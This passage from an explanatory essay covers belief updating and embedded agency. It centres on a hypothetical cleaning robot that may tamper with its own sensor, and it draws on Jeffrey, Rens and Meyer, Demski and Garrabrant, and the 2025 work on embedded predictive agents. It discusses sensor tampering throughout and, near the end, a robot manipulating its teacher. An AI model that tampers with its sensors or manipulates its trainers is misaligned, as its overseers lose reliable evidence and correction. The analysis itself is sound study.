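He also offers a test for whether an agent regards something as under her control: whether its probability follows its desirability. In the strongest version, she would become certain of any option if she learned something that made it the best one. In a weaker version, which suits trying, the option need only become more probable than the information alone would make it. A robot would treat the switch as partly under its control if it expected the switch to be off because an honest reading had become more valuable. If its expectation didn't change, it would be treating the switch as outside its control.

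### Acts as evidence about the world

The calculation that gave .5 after tampering assumed that the robot is equally likely to tamper in clean and dirty rooms, which may be false. Suppose the robot likes green lights and knows from experience that it tampers in 60% of dirty rooms and 20% of clean ones, because it usually has less need to in a clean room. If it finds that it has tampered, its credence that the room is clean should fall from .5 to .2/(.2 + .6), or .25, and the green light should not change that credence further.

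The robot would be mistaken to leave the switch alone *in order to* make the room clean, because in this example tampering is a symptom of dirt and doesn't cause it. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* discusses acts that are "mere symptoms" of conditions an agent would like to promote or prevent. It uses changes in the agent's probabilities to distinguish these acts from acts that promote those conditions.

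*Probability Kinematics and Causality* describes the difference in terms of sources and sinks. In a normal decision, acts are the sources. As the probability of an act changes, the probabilities of other things given that act stay constant, and Jeffrey's rule gives their new unconditional probabilities. In Newcomb problems, like the one with the reliable predictor and two boxes, hypotheses about causes are the sources, and the agent's opinion about what she will do changes in response to them. Similarly, the robot should base its expectation that it will tamper on its opinion about dirt, and its deliberation about the switch shouldn't change that opinion.

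A robot may also have to decide whether an observation resulted from its own act or from something else. Rens and Meyer, in *Probabilistic Belief Update via Mixing Endogenous Actions and Exogenous Events*, give the example of a wizard who lights a fire to chase orcs out of a forest. A witch may have lit one too, and the orcs may leave for other reasons. The wizard hears a cry that might be theirs and has to judge whether they are still in the forest.

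Their first method measures how closely the observation matches what he expected from his own act. They calculate this "endogeny" as .28 for the cry. He would give the orcs a probability of about .86 of still being in the forest if he attributed the cry entirely to his own fire, and .23 if he attributed it entirely to outside events. Weighting these by .28 and .72 gives a probability of about .4.

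Their second method treats the act and the outside events as happening together, and gives .65. Their third uses a causal diagram and gives 0. Rens and Meyer chose the probabilities by subjective judgement, so the figures aren't evidence about any real system, but the disagreement shows how much the result depends on the model that connects acts with observations.

Another problem with the first method is that, when there are only two possible observations, a cry and no cry, its endogeny score is just the probability of the observation given the agent's own act. But whether the cry came from his fire should also depend on how probable outside events would have made it. In the robot's case, a green light was certain if the switch was on, but that alone doesn't show that the switch caused it, because an unaltered sensor would probably have shown green in a clean room too.

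### An agent inside its own model

AIXI can't easily represent the cleaning robot's problem, because AIXI's designers placed it outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to show how being outside the world differs from being part of it. Alexei is playing a video game. He receives information only through the screen and acts only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself as part of the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her surroundings and made of the same kind of parts, and no clear boundary like the screen separates her from them.

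The robot is like Emmy. Its sensor gives it information about the room and is also an object in the room. The robot has to reason about what would happen if it flipped the switch, which is difficult if it already knows it won't, because P(clean | I flip the switch) is undefined when it gives flipping the switch a probability of 0.

Adding a little uncertainty may not help. In the essay's example, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be disastrous and avoids it. The cleaning robot could make the same mistake if it thought it would flip the switch only if a flood had shorted its wiring. It would then expect a wet and dirty room if it flipped the switch. It would avoid tampering, but for a bad reason that could also put it off useful repairs to the sensor.

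The essay discusses a partial remedy in which the agent occasionally tries each available act and learns from the results. With the switch, such experiments would be informative only if the robot had another way to check the room. Otherwise it would see a green light every time it tampered, and a robot with the fixed soft input would take this as evidence that rooms are clean when it tampers.

In a more recent theory, an agent predicts its own acts as well as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents that consider possible "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent can therefore learn about the world from what it finds itself doing, and about itself from what it observes.

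This matters most when an agent's environment includes similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs must each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of the other's. An agent of the new kind recognizes that its own cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates, as a follower of Jeffrey's decision theory would.

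Suppose a second cleaning robot, running the same program, inspects the same room with its own sensor and also reports green. If it has not tampered with its sensor, this is another 9:1 reading in favour of "clean". But if the first robot has discovered that it tampered with its own sensor, the second probably did the same, and its report may be no evidence about the room. A robot that never treated its own acts as evidence would not discount the second report for this reason.

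The theory's strongest results require a "grain of truth", meaning that the real universe is among those the agent considers. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, and in games with others like it, its behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that meets this condition. They build on Catt and colleagues' (2023) version of AIXI, which predicts its own actions, and on reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Earlier work, including Wyeth and colleagues (2025), had used such oracles to let AIXI agents reason about one another.

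No real robot could run these idealized agents. As in the older theory, each agent updates on a definite sequence of observations and acts. If the robot's log were unreliable, the robot would have to treat the log entry as an observation and infer the act itself. The theory allows this if one sets up the universes accordingly, but the robot would still be certain of the entry.

### Does a designed agent need a fixed boundary?

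In Demski's imaginary dialogue, the dogmatic probabilist says he would never design an AI system to have uncertain observations. A camera may be unreliable, but the system eventually receives definite bits from it. The system can be certain of those bits while remaining uncertain about the light that produced them. If engineers worry that the bits will change inside the system, they can run each computation on several machines and compare the results, without making the system reason about its own hardware.

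Jeffrey replies that the error-checking must then count as part of the system's rationality. He also thinks a fixed scheme may be wasteful, because a more flexible system could attach a degree of confidence to each computation and repeat it only when the result mattered enough. He adds that his theory is mainly about human beings, and that the brain may have no separate lower level that removes errors before reasoning begins.

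Both have a point about hardware. If three circuits each make an error one time in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in ten thousand. The vote protects well against stray cosmic rays, but not against the robot's switch, which changes the signal before any of the circuits receive it.

The dogmatic probabilist's best argument is that a clear boundary lets the system reason explicitly about what its observations mean. If uncertain evidence comes in from outside, he says, somebody has simply stipulated a likelihood ratio "with no model". He adds that Jeffrey hasn't removed the boundary, because light doesn't arrive as virtual evidence, and whatever part of the system translates it is the boundary.

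The cleaning robot example supports his view. The robot's fixed soft input was a stipulated response to green, and it failed because the robot had no way to check whether that response still made sense after it had flipped the switch. A robot that was certain only that it had received a green signal could have checked what the signal meant after the flip.

Jeffrey grants that every system translates signals somewhere, but he denies that the system must represent that boundary to itself as a special class of sensory propositions. An agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs can't cleanly separate what it observes from what it concludes by thinking. He argues that once we accept uncertain updates from thinking, we might as well let a programmer or teacher supply virtual evidence about anything, including abstract questions like how to reason. That could be important for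 AI safety, and standard Bayesian designs can't easily accommodate it.

The dogmatic probabilist concedes that this would be a useful way to train a system, though he still suspects there is a fully Bayesian way to do it. To condition on the teacher's message, a robot needs a model of when teachers send such messages and of whether it could have influenced this one. A robot that accepts the teacher's likelihood ratio directly doesn't need that model, but it will accept the same ratio even if it has manipulated the teacher.

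In the discussion after his essay, Demski defended the second approach on practical grounds. To condition on having received a message, an agent has to model everything that could go wrong between the world and the message. The usual guarantees also assume that the truth is somewhere in the agent's model, which a small agent in a large world can't count on. He said he liked Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary, but hadn't seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it.
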